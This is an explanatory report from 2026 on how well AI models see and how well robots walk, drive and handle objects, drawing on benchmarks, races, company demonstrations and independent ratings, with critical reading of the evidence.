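The comparison with actual children is less solid because it rests on few questions and few children. Chen and colleagues gave 20 of the questions to children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, with 20 children in each group, all from one school. Gemini did better than the three-year-olds but worse than the six-year-olds by about 20 percentage points, or about four questions. Most other models did worse than the three-year-olds.

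Newer models do much better on BabyVision. Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.7% in August 2026, and 85.6% when it could write and run code. Its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B, had scored 28.9% without code. But the new model improved far less on other visual tests. Its score rose only from 62.5 to 65.5 on ERQA, a set of questions about scenes a robot might face, and from 84.1 to 85.9 on RealWorldQA, which uses everyday photographs. The gain on BabyVision may therefore come largely from training on similar puzzles. Examples for such training are easy to get, since Chen and colleagues alone collected 1,400.

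### Pictures that need more than one look

In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues published a harder test, ActiveVision, with pictures that are difficult to put into words. Its 17 tasks, with five pictures each, involve counting things, following a path, or comparing details in different parts of the picture. A program draws random shapes and curves, so the right answer is known exactly, and an image generator then turns the drawing into a realistic scene. For instance, tangled loops become ropes on driftwood.

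Three people averaged 96.1%, taking about half a minute per picture. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum made each picture nearly a hundred times more expensive but increased its correct answers only from 2 to 9 out of 85. In crowded pictures, the models counted too few items. When listing the points along a path, they usually went wrong within the first step or two. Some models answered "none" to nearly every question about differences between two pictures.

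Zhang and colleagues also tested agents that could write and run their own image-processing code. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5, solved 50.6% of the pictures, at an average of 14 minutes and $7.63 each. Code worked well for matching shapes but often failed on realistic textures. One picture showed a network of beads and strands on cobblestones, and the agent had to count the enclosed areas. In a connected network, the number of enclosed areas equals the number of strands minus beads, plus one. The agent's code found 67 strands and 56 beads, which gives 12 areas. The picture had 77 strands and 68 beads, which gives 10. The agent didn't notice that its code had missed some beads, though a person would have seen this at a glance.

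ActiveVision gives credit only for exact answers, so a model that counts 19 loops out of 20 gets none, and the scores somewhat understate how well the models see. However, the people who took the test were graded the same way and hardly ever failed. Leading models were clearly still weak at counting and tracing in cluttered pictures in July 2026, though, as with ClockBench, stronger models have come out since the test was run.

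### What a robot has to see

A robot needs to know much more about an object than its name. *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (Newman, 2026) gives examples of unsolved problems: picking an object out of a crowded scene, knowing where to grasp it, and not knocking something over.

If a drinking glass were lying on its side in a sink, partly under a plate, with a fork inside it and a bowl next to it, a current model would probably name all four objects correctly. To pick up the glass, a robot also needs its pose, which normally takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. Five are enough for a plain glass, because turning it about its own axis changes nothing, but a mug needs all six because of its handle. Small errors matter, because if the robot misjudged the tilt of a 15-centimetre glass by 6.5 degrees, GPT-4.1's average error with a single clock hand, the far end would be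 1.7 centimetres from where the robot expected it.

Measuring distance is harder with glass than with most materials. Many robots use two cameras side by side and measure how far each point shifts between the two images. The distance is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d},$$

where $B$ is the gap between the cameras, $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $d$ is the shift in pixels. With $f = 600$ and a gap of 5 centimetres, a point on the glass 50 centimetres away shifts by 60 pixels, and the bottom of the sink, 60 centimetres away, shifts by 50. But the cameras see the sink through the glass. If the software matches the scratches on the steel and not the faint reflections on the glass, it measures a shift of 50 pixels and puts the surface 10 centimetres too deep. The gripper then runs into the glass before the robot expects to touch anything.

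The robot also has to choose where to hold the glass. If its fingers are 2 centimetres thick and the gap between the glass and the bowl is 1 centimetre, it can't grip the glass around the middle. It could put one finger inside the rim, but the fork is in the way. It can't see whether the part of the glass under the plate is cracked.

Finally, the robot has to predict what will move. The plate is resting on the glass and will drop if the glass comes out first, and the fork will slide as soon as the glass tilts. A better order is to lift the plate away, take out the fork and then pick up the glass. A single photograph may not show which object is holding up which, or whether the glass is slippery with soap, though a robot with a sense of touch could feel the soap. As the gripper comes closer, it also blocks the camera's view of the place it is about to touch.

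Google's Gemini Robotics ER models (short for "embodied reasoning") interpret camera images and plan the steps, while other software controls the arm. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) lists three areas of improvement in the 30 July version: video understanding, tool orchestration and collaboration between robots. Better video understanding could help a robot at the sink detect that the plate has started to slide. Tool orchestration means calling on other programs, such as one that calculates grasps, and combining their results. With two robots, one could hold up the plate while the other took the glass.

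Hansen and Xu call the new model "a step change", but this is a company's description of its own product, not a measurement. A model made for robots doesn't necessarily see better than a general one. An earlier version, Gemini Robotics ER 1.5, read 15% of the clocks on ClockBench, while Google's general model, Gemini 3 Pro, read 28.9%. Better planning can't make up for a wrong measurement. If the cameras measure the distance to the sink instead of the glass, even a perfect plan will send the gripper 10 centimetres too far.

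## Why have walking, running and driving advanced so far?

A robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off its path and do no harm, but the same error would ruin an attempt to grasp a glass. Rivière and Denain (2026) use this comparison in *Where Autonomy Works* to explain why navigation was the most mature of the robot abilities they assessed for the research group Epoch AI in February 2026. A robot that is only travelling also doesn't have to control how hard it presses on things, and what it learns in simulation carries over to the real world more reliably.

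A legged robot has to stay on its feet before it can navigate. In 2015 humanoids fell over constantly, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026). They fall far less now, mainly because engineers program them differently and use better motors.

### How a legged robot learns to move

A standing robot is unstable, like a broom balanced on a palm. Engineers used to describe this with the linear inverted pendulum, a model that treats the robot as a single weight on top of a leg. If the weight stays at height $h$ and is a distance $x$ in front of the foot, its forward acceleration is

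$$\ddot{x} = \frac{g}{h}\,x,$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The further the robot leans, the faster it tips. Suppose the weight is 90 centimetres up and starts at rest, 2 centimetres too far forward. After 0.4 seconds it is 4 centimetres forward, and after 0.8 seconds it is 14. The robot has to move its foot or shift its body early, while the error is still small.

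Engineers once wrote controllers by hand from simplified equations such as the pendulum model. Scott Kuindersma, who worked for many years at the robot maker Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that this model has "gone by the wayside". The controller is now a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which is also used to train language models to reason.

Engineers first build a software copy of the robot, with the size and weight of every part and the limits of every motor. They run thousands of copies at once in a simulator. Many times a second, a neural network takes in each copy's joint angles, joint speeds and tilt, and outputs a command for each motor. The simulator then calculates how the body moves.

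A program scores the result. For walking, it may give points for staying upright and moving at the requested speed, and deduct points for jerky movements or wasted energy. A copy that falls stops earning points and starts again. At first nearly all the copies fall immediately, but some stay up slightly longer. Training makes those copies' movements more likely, and a steady gait develops over millions of attempts.

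A network that practises in only one simulation will come to depend on that simulation's details. If the simulated floor always has the same grip, the network may learn a stride that slips on a slightly smoother real floor. Engineers therefore vary the conditions at random, which they call domain randomisation. One copy of the simulation may have a slippery floor and a robot whose torso is 2 kilograms too heavy, while another has a floor with good grip but motors that respond 10 milliseconds late. The network has to find movements that work across the whole range. When engineers load it onto the real robot, the real floor and motors are likely to fall within that range. If the conditions vary too much, the network tends to move cautiously on every floor because it must be ready for the worst one.

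Helix 02, the control system that Figure AI released in early 2026, learned to balance this way. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes three layers. System 2 interprets the scene and instructions such as "Walk to the dishwasher and open it". System 1 turns camera images and touch into target positions for the joints, 200 times a second. System 0, a small network with 10 million weights, handles balance and sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second, so it can correct the robot's posture five times for each new target.

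Figure trained System 0 entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 parallel environments with extensive randomisation. Even at real-time speed, these would provide almost 23 years of practice every hour. A real robot could never practise that much, and each early fall would damage it.

Figure didn't write separate rewards for walking, turning and crouching. It took more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, adapted the recordings to the robot's joints, and trained the network to follow them. One common formula for this kind of reward is

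$$r = e^{-k\lVert q - q^{*}\rVert^{2}},$$

where $q$ lists the robot's joint angles, $q^{*}$ lists the person's at the same moment, and $k$ sets how strict the scoring is. The reward is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the robot's pose departs from the person's. Copying people in this way gives the robot a natural gait without anyone having to define one. The network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, according to Figure.

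In Figure's main demonstration, a humanoid spent four minutes unloading and reloading a dishwasher without a person steering it. It walked while holding dishes, shut a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. This is good evidence that the controller can keep the robot balanced while its arms move and carry loads. But Figure gives no success rate over repeated runs, so it's unclear how often the robot would fall or drop something.

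The method is several years old. In 2021 Cassie, a two-legged robot from Oregon State University, ran 5 kilometres outdoors after training in simulation. Jonathan Hurst, one of its creators, believes it was the first two-legged robot to control its own gait outdoors with reinforcement learning, according to Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026). Alan Fern, who also worked on Cassie, thinks the fast robots of 2026 probably use the same method, and attributes their improvement to "good old-fashioned engineering and investment".

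### The races of 2026

All five robots in Tiangong Ultra's 100-metre final beat Usain Bolt's record, according to *Autonomous athletes* (相, 2026). Robots also beat the human records at 400 and 1,500 metres at the World Humanoid Robot Games in August, and had beaten the half-marathon record in April.

| Distance | Winning robot, 2025 | Winning robot, 2026 | Men's world record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 21.50 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
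| 400 m | 1 min 28.03 s | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| 1,500 m | 6 min 34.40 s | 2 min 21.64 s | 3 min 26 s |
| Half-marathon | 2 h 40 min 42 s | 50 min 26 s | 57 min 20 s |

News reports differ on the first of these 2025 times. Global Times gives the best 100-metre time that year as just over 12 seconds, but 相 and the Beijing newspaper 新京报's *解码机器人赛跑* (2026) give the winner's time as 21.50 seconds. If the slower time is right, many healthy adults could have beaten the 2025 champion, and the improvement in one year was much larger than it would be using the Global Times figure.

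The entry rules require a robot to have a torso, two arms, two legs and its own power supply, with no trailing cables, according to the roboticist Jonathan Roberts. Teams therefore can't use wheels instead of legs. The robots also had to run without human control in every track event except the obstacle races, according to 北京青年报's *第二届世界人形机器人运动会｜“天工”机器人为何能屡破赛事纪录* (2026).

People still started and stopped the robots. An operator listened for the starting gun and sent the command to run, so any false start was the operator's mistake. The teams had also mapped the arena in three dimensions beforehand. Each robot used a ranging sensor on its head to find its position on the map to within centimetres, and followed a planned line around the track. In 2025 most autonomous robots used cameras to follow the painted lane lines, and many wandered out of their lanes, according to 新京报.

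Stopping was harder. At the 2025 games, operators ran behind the robots with remote controls, but a year later the robots were too fast for them to keep up. Officials told the operators over an intercom when to send the stop command, and put a padded barrier at the end of the 100 metres. A robot that finishes in 8.64 seconds is on average about 2.5 times as fast as one that takes 21.50 seconds, so at the same weight it has about six times as much kinetic energy. On the opening day, most of the sprinters ran into the padding and one caught fire, according to Scientific American's *The humanoid robot ‘Olympics’ is as ridiculous as it is impressive*.

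The robots coped better with some disturbances during a race. *Can humanoid robots move beyond the games?* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner of the 400 metres tripped over a rival lying on the track, regained its balance and still finished in 38.15 seconds. Nobody could have scripted that recovery in advance, and it is the kind of response that training with random disturbances should produce. However, one recovery doesn't show how often a robot would manage it.

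Obstacles slowed the robots considerably. The winning time in the 400-metre obstacle race was 4 minutes 11.44 seconds, according to *Day 3 of World Humanoid Robot Games highlights speed, agility, stability* (Zhang and Chen, 2026). A day earlier, the same team had won the flat 400 metres for smaller robots in 45.66 seconds, possibly with a different robot. The obstacle course took more than five times as long, even though the rules let people steer. A developer from the Beijing centre that built the robots told Zhang and Chen that the main difficulty was controlling the whole body in response to what the robot perceives. Running on a flat track requires less of this because there is little to perceive.

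The half-marathon, on 19 April 2026, allowed remote control, but officials multiplied the time of each remotely controlled robot by 1.2, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026). Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) reports that a remotely controlled robot from the phone maker Honor finished in 48 minutes 19 seconds. The penalty raised its time to about 57 minutes 59 seconds, so the title went to Lightning, an autonomous Honor robot that took 50 minutes 26 seconds.

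The course had more than ten types of terrain, including slopes, curves and narrow sections. The robots ran in separate lanes from the human runners and started 30 seconds apart, and a judge in a golf cart followed each one. Organisers told Scientific American that 38% of the entries ran autonomously. Every team had rehearsed on the course, and support crews followed the robots. The robot Lightning hit a barricade, fell, and needed its handlers to stand it up again. Even so, the race showed a gain in endurance. Only six of the 20 teams in the 2025 race had finished, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026).

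Fern accepts that the robots without a pilot were autonomous, but calls this "specialized autonomy" because they followed a route they already had. He would have found it more interesting scientifically to see a robot squeeze through a crowded, unfamiliar market without hitting anyone, and no robot in the race attempted anything like that.

### Stairs and doors

In March 2026 Quanta Magazine asked two roboticists whether their best-known humanoids could handle any staircase or doorway. Hurst, who co-founded Agility Robotics after his work on Cassie, answered "Not reliably" about the company's robot, Digit. Kuindersma didn't think the problem was "totally solved" for Boston Dynamics' Atlas. Both robots can probably manage a staircase or door that their engineers have prepared for, but handling all of them is still difficult.

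A walking robot loses most of its margin for error on stairs. A step is typically about 28 centimetres deep, so a foot 25 centimetres long has 3 centimetres to spare, and an error of 10 centimetres leaves a large part of it hanging over the edge. The robot also has to measure the height of each step, because a foot that swings too low will catch. If the robot is carrying a laundry basket, its head cameras may not be able to see the steps.

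A door adds contact forces. A robot arm that holds its position stiffly acts like a strong spring, and pushes back with a force

$$F = k\,\Delta x,$$

where $\Delta x$ is the distance between where the hand is and where the controller wants it, and $k$ is the stiffness. A door handle moves along an arc. If the robot has misjudged the arc by 2 centimetres and its stiffness is 5,000 newtons per metre, it pulls sideways on the handle with 100 newtons, about the weight of a 10-kilogram bag. With a stiffness of 250 newtons per metre, the same mistake produces only 5 newtons. But an arm that soft in every direction may be unable to open a heavy door. The arm should be stiff along the arc and soft across it, which requires the robot to work out which way the door swings.

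Pulling also affects balance. If a 60-kilogram robot pulls with 40 newtons on a handle 1 metre above the floor, it has to lean back by nearly 7 centimetres to avoid tipping forward. When the latch gives way, the pull disappears and the robot is leaning nearly 7 centimetres too far back. A person feels the latch release and shifts their weight almost at once.

For more than 40 years, engineers have been able to make a robot arm behave like an adjustable spring, but the older methods need detailed knowledge of the robot, its surroundings and the task. Newer learned controllers mostly aim for positions and control force only indirectly. Robots can compensate by moving slowly, so that small errors do less damage. Atlas therefore moves slowly when it grasps car parts and fluidly when it touches only the floor, according to Quanta Magazine.

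### Robots that find their own way

Robots that don't need legs or hands have come much further in everyday use. Rivière and Denain rated tasks on a five-level scale that runs from early research to commercial use of proven value. All three of their navigation tasks had reached at least the fourth level, pilot use in the real world. Only one of their eleven industrial and household tasks, picking varied items in a warehouse, had got that far.

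Underwater inspection was the navigation task in production. A small submarine called Hydrus can film pipes and cables at depths of up to 300 metres, a job that would otherwise need divers or a remotely operated vehicle. Its maker publishes no reliability figures, but Rivière and Denain infer from several years of commercial use that such vehicles succeed well over 99% of the time. Commercial use is weaker evidence than a measured success rate, because a customer might keep using a robot that sometimes fails if the alternative is sending down a diver.

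Food delivery is still at the pilot stage. Wheeled robots deliver for Uber Eats in parts of Japan, and drones deliver in a few American cities, all within small zones. The robots are generally reliable but occasionally get stuck, sometimes in the middle of a road. Drones avoid this by flying over traffic.

The last task was to carry a person through a large building, such as a hospital, and no single robot could do all of it. Self-driving wheelchairs take passengers between floors at Narita Airport in Japan, using a link to the lifts, though they may follow fixed routes. Other robots have opened doors and used lifts in research demonstrations, but they took at least five times as long as a person to use the lifts. Moving through a building is therefore easier for robots than operating its doors and lifts.

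Most of these robots work in places mapped in advance, and Rivière and Denain found little evidence of how well they would work in a new building. Batteries also limit how long many of them can work. But a robot doesn't have to work everywhere to be useful, and navigation robots can be built for one kind of terrain. Mining companies run thousands of self-driving trucks at remote sites, and NASA's Ingenuity helicopter flew 72 times on Mars, where signals from Earth took minutes to arrive.

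### Self-driving cars

Driverless taxis are the biggest success in this area. Apollo Go, a Chinese service from Baidu, provided 11 million driverless rides in 2025, and both it and Waymo have probably grown since. Stanford HAI describes self-driving vehicles as a notable exception to the rule that robots struggle in unstructured environments.

A typical driverless taxi uses cameras, radar and laser sensors to find its position on a detailed map and to detect the vehicles and people around it. Software predicts where each will go in the next few seconds, compares several possible paths, and picks one that keeps a safe distance. The car repeats this process many times a second.

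Driving is easier for a robot than housework in several ways. A car mainly has to steer, accelerate and brake, while a humanoid has to coordinate dozens of joints. A car 2 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 75 centimetres to spare on each side. Roads have markings and traffic rules, and the car should touch nothing except the road. If the software can't interpret a situation, the car can often slow down or stop, although stopping in traffic can be dangerous. A robot halfway through lifting a pan of hot soup can't stop as easily.

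The services also limit the conditions the cars face. They operate in areas the companies have mapped, so success in one city doesn't show that a car could drive in an unfamiliar one. Heavy rain or snow can interfere with the cars' laser sensors and hide lane markings, so they run mostly in good weather. The amount of remote help also matters, because a service that needs one helper for every fifty cars is much closer to full autonomy than one that needs a helper for every two, even if passengers notice no difference.

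Stanford HAI calls the early safety records of self-driving vehicles promising. Fatal crashes are rare, so showing that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers takes a lot of driving. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the American rate. An equally dangerous fleet would have about a 5% chance ($e^{-3}$) of driving 300 million miles without one. So even a fleet with no fatal crashes would have to drive about that far before its record was convincing. If Waymo's trips averaged five miles, its fleet would need more than two and a half years to cover that distance at the late-2025 rate of about 450,000 trips a week. Crashes that cause injuries are much more common, so companies can show an improvement on those far sooner.

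The result also depends on which human drivers the taxis are compared with. National crash rates include drunk drivers, old cars, icy roads and fast rural highways, while the taxis are new cars that mostly drive in cities in good weather. A fair comparison would use people driving on the same streets in the same conditions. It would also count how often remote helpers stepped in, since they may have prevented some crashes.

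## How well can robots handle objects?

Robots handle objects reliably when the setting is fixed and the items are similar, such as when folding towels all day in a commercial laundry. In unfamiliar homes they can finish some longer chores, but a humanoid in a large test in September 2026 failed nearly half the time. Unlike self-driving cars, these robots have to touch things on purpose and control what happens next.

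### From a picture to a movement

Most of the newer robots run on vision-language-action models. Suppose a two-armed robot gets the instruction "put the cup in the sink". Cameras on its head and wrists each take a picture. The model turns the pictures into tokens, much as a chatbot does, and adds tokens for the words and for the current angle of each joint. It then produces an action chunk, a short sequence of motor commands. If each arm has six joints and a gripper, one command is a list of 14 target positions. At 50 commands a second, a one-second chunk contains 700 numbers. The robot carries out all or part of the chunk, takes new pictures and computes the next chunk.

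A large network may need a tenth of a second to process the pictures, which is too slow for 50 separate decisions a second. Producing many commands at once avoids this problem and makes the movement smoother, but the robot reacts late. If the cup slips just after the cameras take their pictures, the arm keeps following a plan based on the cup's old position. Figure's *Helix* describes reducing the delay by using a slow network for goals and a fast one for movements. Helix 02 uses the same split.

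General chatbots are much worse at moving a robot arm directly. Anthropic found that they did far better when they only supervised a smaller vision-language-action model that proposed the movements. On most tasks, this combination still did worse than the vision-language-action model alone, because the chatbot sometimes overruled good movements. The best supervisors reduced performance only slightly, though, and they helped on tasks that the vision-language-action model couldn't do alone.

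### Learning from demonstrations

The model learns mainly by copying people. Someone teleoperates the robot through the task hundreds of times while a computer records the camera images and the commands, as the roboticist Benjie Holson explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Each moment of a recording becomes a training example, with the images at that moment as the input and the operator's commands over the next second as the desired output. A 30-second demonstration at 50 commands a second gives about 1,500 examples, though neighbouring ones are nearly identical.

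Simple copying goes wrong when people do the same thing in different ways. Suppose a bottle stands between the robot's hand and the cup. In half the demonstrations the operator moved the hand 10 centimetres left of the bottle, and in the other half 10 centimetres right. If training penalises the squared distance from the operator's path, the output with the lowest average penalty is the mean of the two paths, which goes straight into the bottle.

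Many recent models avoid this with a method called flow matching. Let $A$ be the operator's chunk of commands and $\varepsilon$ a list of random numbers of the same length. Training mixes them in a random proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1,

$$A_\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon,$$

and adjusts a network $v$ to predict the direction from the random numbers to the real commands. The penalty is

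$$\lVert v(A_\tau, \tau, o) - (A - \varepsilon)\rVert^2,$$

where $o$ is everything the robot has observed. When the robot is working, the computer starts from fresh random numbers and moves them in the predicted direction in a few small steps, often about ten. Some starting points end up as the path to the left and others as the path to the right, and few end up in between.

Copying also leaves robots poorly prepared to recover from mistakes, even with flow matching. Skilled operators seldom make mistakes, so their recordings contain few situations in which the gripper has half missed the cup. A robot in that position has little to copy and may make the error worse. Developers can record people deliberately recovering from mistakes. They can also let the robot practise and use reinforcement learning to make successful attempts more likely.

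Demonstrations take a lot of people's time, so developers usually pretrain a model on a broad mixture of data and then fine-tune it, or train it further, on the task they want. The Toyota Research Institute compared one such model with models trained on only one task each. Across 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones, the pretrained model did at least as well on nearly every task, according to Rivière and Denain. Among companies tackling the hardest household and industrial tasks, they found none that still trained models from scratch.

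### Eleven tasks and their ratings

Rivière and Denain's February 2026 ratings give the widest view of what these methods had achieved. "Validated in the lab" means robots had shown most of the required abilities with reasonable reliability under controlled conditions. "Significant limits" means they had shown individual skills under severe constraints, and "early research" means they had shown only fragments of the task.

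| Task | Rating, February 2026 | What robots had shown |
|---|---|---|
| Pick varied items in a warehouse | In production | Regular work in real warehouses |
| Sort packages on a conveyor belt | Validated in the lab | Over 95% accuracy for an hour, about four times slower than a worker |
| Fold basic laundry | Validated in the lab | Towels for commercial clients, and clothes in an unfamiliar home |
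| Tidy a bedroom | Validated in the lab | Every part of the task, including in new homes, but often not at the first try |
| Connect cables inside a PC | Significant limits | Plugs pushed into ports that were easy to reach |
| Insert small objects precisely | Significant limits | Keys, earphones and shoelaces, typically 3 to 5 times slower than people |
| Water plants | Significant limits | The whole task, but with spills and water on the leaves |
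| Clean a kitchen | Significant limits | Loading a dishwasher and wiping surfaces, by different robots |
| Take out the rubbish | Significant limits | Carrying a bag, but not closing it or lifting it from an indoor bin |
| Assemble IKEA furniture | Early research | Holding one type of plank while a person drove the screws |
| Cook simple meals | Early research | Single steps, such as grilling meat that a person had cut up |

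Each rating depends on how Rivière and Denain defined the task. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug flexible cables into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed. This didn't raise the rating for cables, because the rated task was to work inside a cramped computer case. Cooking has a low rating partly because the robot also had to learn new recipes from fewer than ten demonstrations, so a robot that could make one good sandwich would still have been far from passing.

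Some ratings may also be out of date. In February, package sorting was rated as validated only in the lab, based on an hour-long video. Figure's Helix 02 has since handled a logistics task by itself for 200 hours, which would probably justify a higher rating if the work was done in a real warehouse.

### Boxes, towels and keys

Warehouse robots are the most reliable of the group. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, takes items from storage and packs them into compartments. It adjusts its grip for anything from a book to a bag of sweets, and handles each item at close to human speed. Stretch, from Boston Dynamics, unloads heavy cardboard boxes from containers, apparently faster than people. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such robots succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. A robot that makes 5,000 picks a day would fail 50 times at 99% and 5 times at 99.9%.

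These robots adapt well to new objects but hardly at all to new places. Vulcan works in an area without people and can move only a short way in any direction. When it can't handle an item, it calls a person. Stretch can't start until an employee brings it to the container. Unlike a home, a warehouse can be arranged around these limits.

Folding towels is the next most reliable task. A DYNA Robotics robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% passed the quality check. That left up to 2,000 rejects, or about 22 a day, which a laundry can easily refold by hand. DYNA's model also folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without human help, and 99.4% came out right. DYNA puts the speed at about 60% of a person's. But the robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, which means a person would still need about a minute, so either the fold was elaborate or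 the comparison overstates the robot's relative speed.

Clothes are harder because they vary in shape. Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that trains models for many kinds of robot, reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but 75% on jeans. Its robots take about five times as long as a person to fold a towel, at least ten times as long for jeans, and about twenty times as long for a T-shirt that is inside out. One of the company's models could fold 50 unfamiliar items in an unfamiliar home. DYNA's robot has folded clothes in an office lobby, a car park and an exhibition hall, and managed unfamiliar garments, though probably not unfamiliar types.

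Slowness matters less at home than it seems to. If a robot spends an hour on the laundry while its owner is at work, the owner still saves time. In a factory, a robot can make up for some of its slowness by working 20 hours a day.

Physical Intelligence tested a wider range of skills in December 2025. Holson had proposed a "Robot Olympics" of everyday tasks in five categories, each with a bronze, a silver and a gold challenge. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) reports that a robot earned gold in three categories by going through a self-closing door, using a key and washing a greasy pan. It earned silver in the other two by turning a sock inside out and picking up imitation dog mess with a plastic bag. Its gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, which ruled out one of the two remaining gold challenges.

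The robots succeeded in 52% of trials on average. With credit for partly finished tasks, the average was 72%. The medals therefore mean that a robot could do each task, but not consistently. Physical Intelligence says it didn't do everything it could to raise the success rate, and most tasks took under nine hours of new demonstrations. The company also fine-tuned an ordinary vision-language model, which had no robot pretraining, on the same tasks. That model never succeeded and completed an average of 9% of each task.

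This is strong evidence that pretraining helps a robot learn a new task from little data, but much weaker evidence of transfer to new objects. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key the right way round without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks, and Physical Intelligence didn't show it opening any others. The robot was also about five times slower than a person.

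Holson had expected robots that can't feel force to be unable to do some of the tasks. He told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what cameras and simple grippers could do. With enough demonstrations, the robots spread peanut butter and inserted keys by sight alone.

### Two simulated benchmarks

Robots seem to handle objects well on RLBench and poorly on BEHAVIOR-1K, with best scores of 89.4% and 12.4% in the Stanford HAI report. Both benchmarks run in simulation, RLBench in CoppeliaSim and BEHAVIOR-1K in OmniGibson, so the gap can't come from one of them using real kitchens.

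Most of the gap comes from the size of the tasks. In RLBench, a single arm stands at a table with everything it needs within reach, and a typical task takes a few movements. In BEHAVIOR-1K, the robot moves through a furnished house. To put away Halloween decorations, for example, it has to find them, open the storage, carry each item there, and close the storage. If a robot did 19 separate tasks in a row, each with RLBench's 89.4% chance of success, it would complete all of them about 12% of the time. The two scores could therefore reflect a similar level of skill at each movement.

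The amount of training data explains less, because the BEHAVIOR-1K competition supplied about 200 demonstrations of each task, twice as many as RLBench, and its demonstrations were much longer.

News reports sometimes omit that the robots were simulated. In *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, Ticong (2026) converted the 12.4% success rate into a failure rate and reported that humanoid robots fail roughly 88% of household tasks, although no physical humanoid was tested.

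In trials on real robots, someone has to put everything back after every attempt. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* points out that language benchmarks don't require this. It also reports that in RoboArena, a project in which volunteers compare pairs of robot models on real hardware, some teams signed up to assess models but often left the assessments unfinished. Large tests on real robots are therefore rare.

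### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure ran one of these large tests for Helix 2.5, the model it released on 17 September 2026. The company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and sent in its humanoid, Figure 03, to tidy toys, fold towels and make beds. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, wrote that the robot worked "without any new training".

That is true of the homes and the objects but not of the chores. Figure had fine-tuned the model on each of the three chores, using data from other places and none from the 30 homes, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. An AI model and human reviewers checked that the toys, towels and bedding were absent from the data for the chores. Figure also used one version of the model for each chore, without adjusting it between homes.

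The robot got credit only for completing a whole task. It had to put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, or fold four towels and put them all in a basket. For the bed, it had to place the pillows correctly and pull the duvet flat up to the top third of the mattress. A trial counted as a failure if a person intervened for safety or time ran out. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) describes the evaluation as blind, which normally means that the people judging the trials didn't know which model was running.

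The results for each chore come from 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026).

| Chore | Successes | Trials | Full-task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a bed | 94 | 140 | 67% |
| Folding four towels | 87 | 140 | 62% |
| Tidying 13 to 15 toys | 56 | 140 | 40% |
| All three | 237 | 420 | 56% |

Chance alone could have moved the overall figure by a few points. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be

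$$0.564 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.564 \times 0.436}{420}} = 0.564 \pm 0.047,$$

or about 52% to 61%. But the trials weren't fully independent, because on average 14 of them took place in each home. A cramped bedroom or a dark floor could have spoiled several at once. If outcomes within the same home had a correlation of 0.1, the variance would be $1 + 13 \times 0.1 = 2.3$ times as large, and the interval would widen to about 49% to 64%. The true correlation could be higher or lower. Either interval applies only to homes like these, and 极客公园's reporter thought they still looked rather like 30 well-lit show homes.

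A version of the model without pretraining succeeded in only about 9% of trials, so pretraining clearly made a large difference, even with the wider interval. Both versions had the same design and the same data for the chores, and both started from random weights. The pretraining data, called Index, is a collection of human behaviour.

The 9% is a low baseline, however, because it comes from a model that started with random weights. Helix 02, the previous model, started as a vision-language model already trained on images and text. A fairer baseline for Helix 2.5 would have started the same way and then been trained on the same three chores. Figure's comparison shows that pretraining on human behaviour is much better than no pretraining, but not how much it adds to the kind of pretraining that other companies use.

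None of the test chores made up more than 1.9% of Index, according to 腾讯科技. This suggests that the robot learned from human behaviour in general and not only from people folding towels. But 1.9% can still be a lot of recordings. Figure says Index grows by about 35 minutes of recordings every second, or some 50,000 hours a day, and 1.9% of one day's recordings would be more than 900 hours.

Figure also trained models on four amounts of Index data, the largest eight times the smallest. Each doubling reduced the error in predicting the robot's next action. From the results for the three smaller amounts, Figure predicted the error for the largest almost exactly. The company compares this with the scaling laws of language models, which let developers estimate how much a larger training run will help. But a robot can get slightly better at predicting movements without succeeding more often at chores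 such as making beds. Figure would need success rates for all four amounts of data to show that performance on chores improves just as steadily.

Figure's robot could recover from some mistakes. 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026) describes a company video in which the robot missed the last toy, changed its angle and tried again. Tidying the room took about a minute and a half, with a person handing over the basket. Folding four towels took more than five minutes.

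Tony Zhao, who runs Sunday Robotics, a rival maker of household robots, wrote that useful work requires both generalisation and reliability, and pointed out that the robot failed almost half the time. Owners may not want to leave such a robot unsupervised in a home with glasses, children and pets. Sunday's model folded 778 of 785 garments, or 99.1%.

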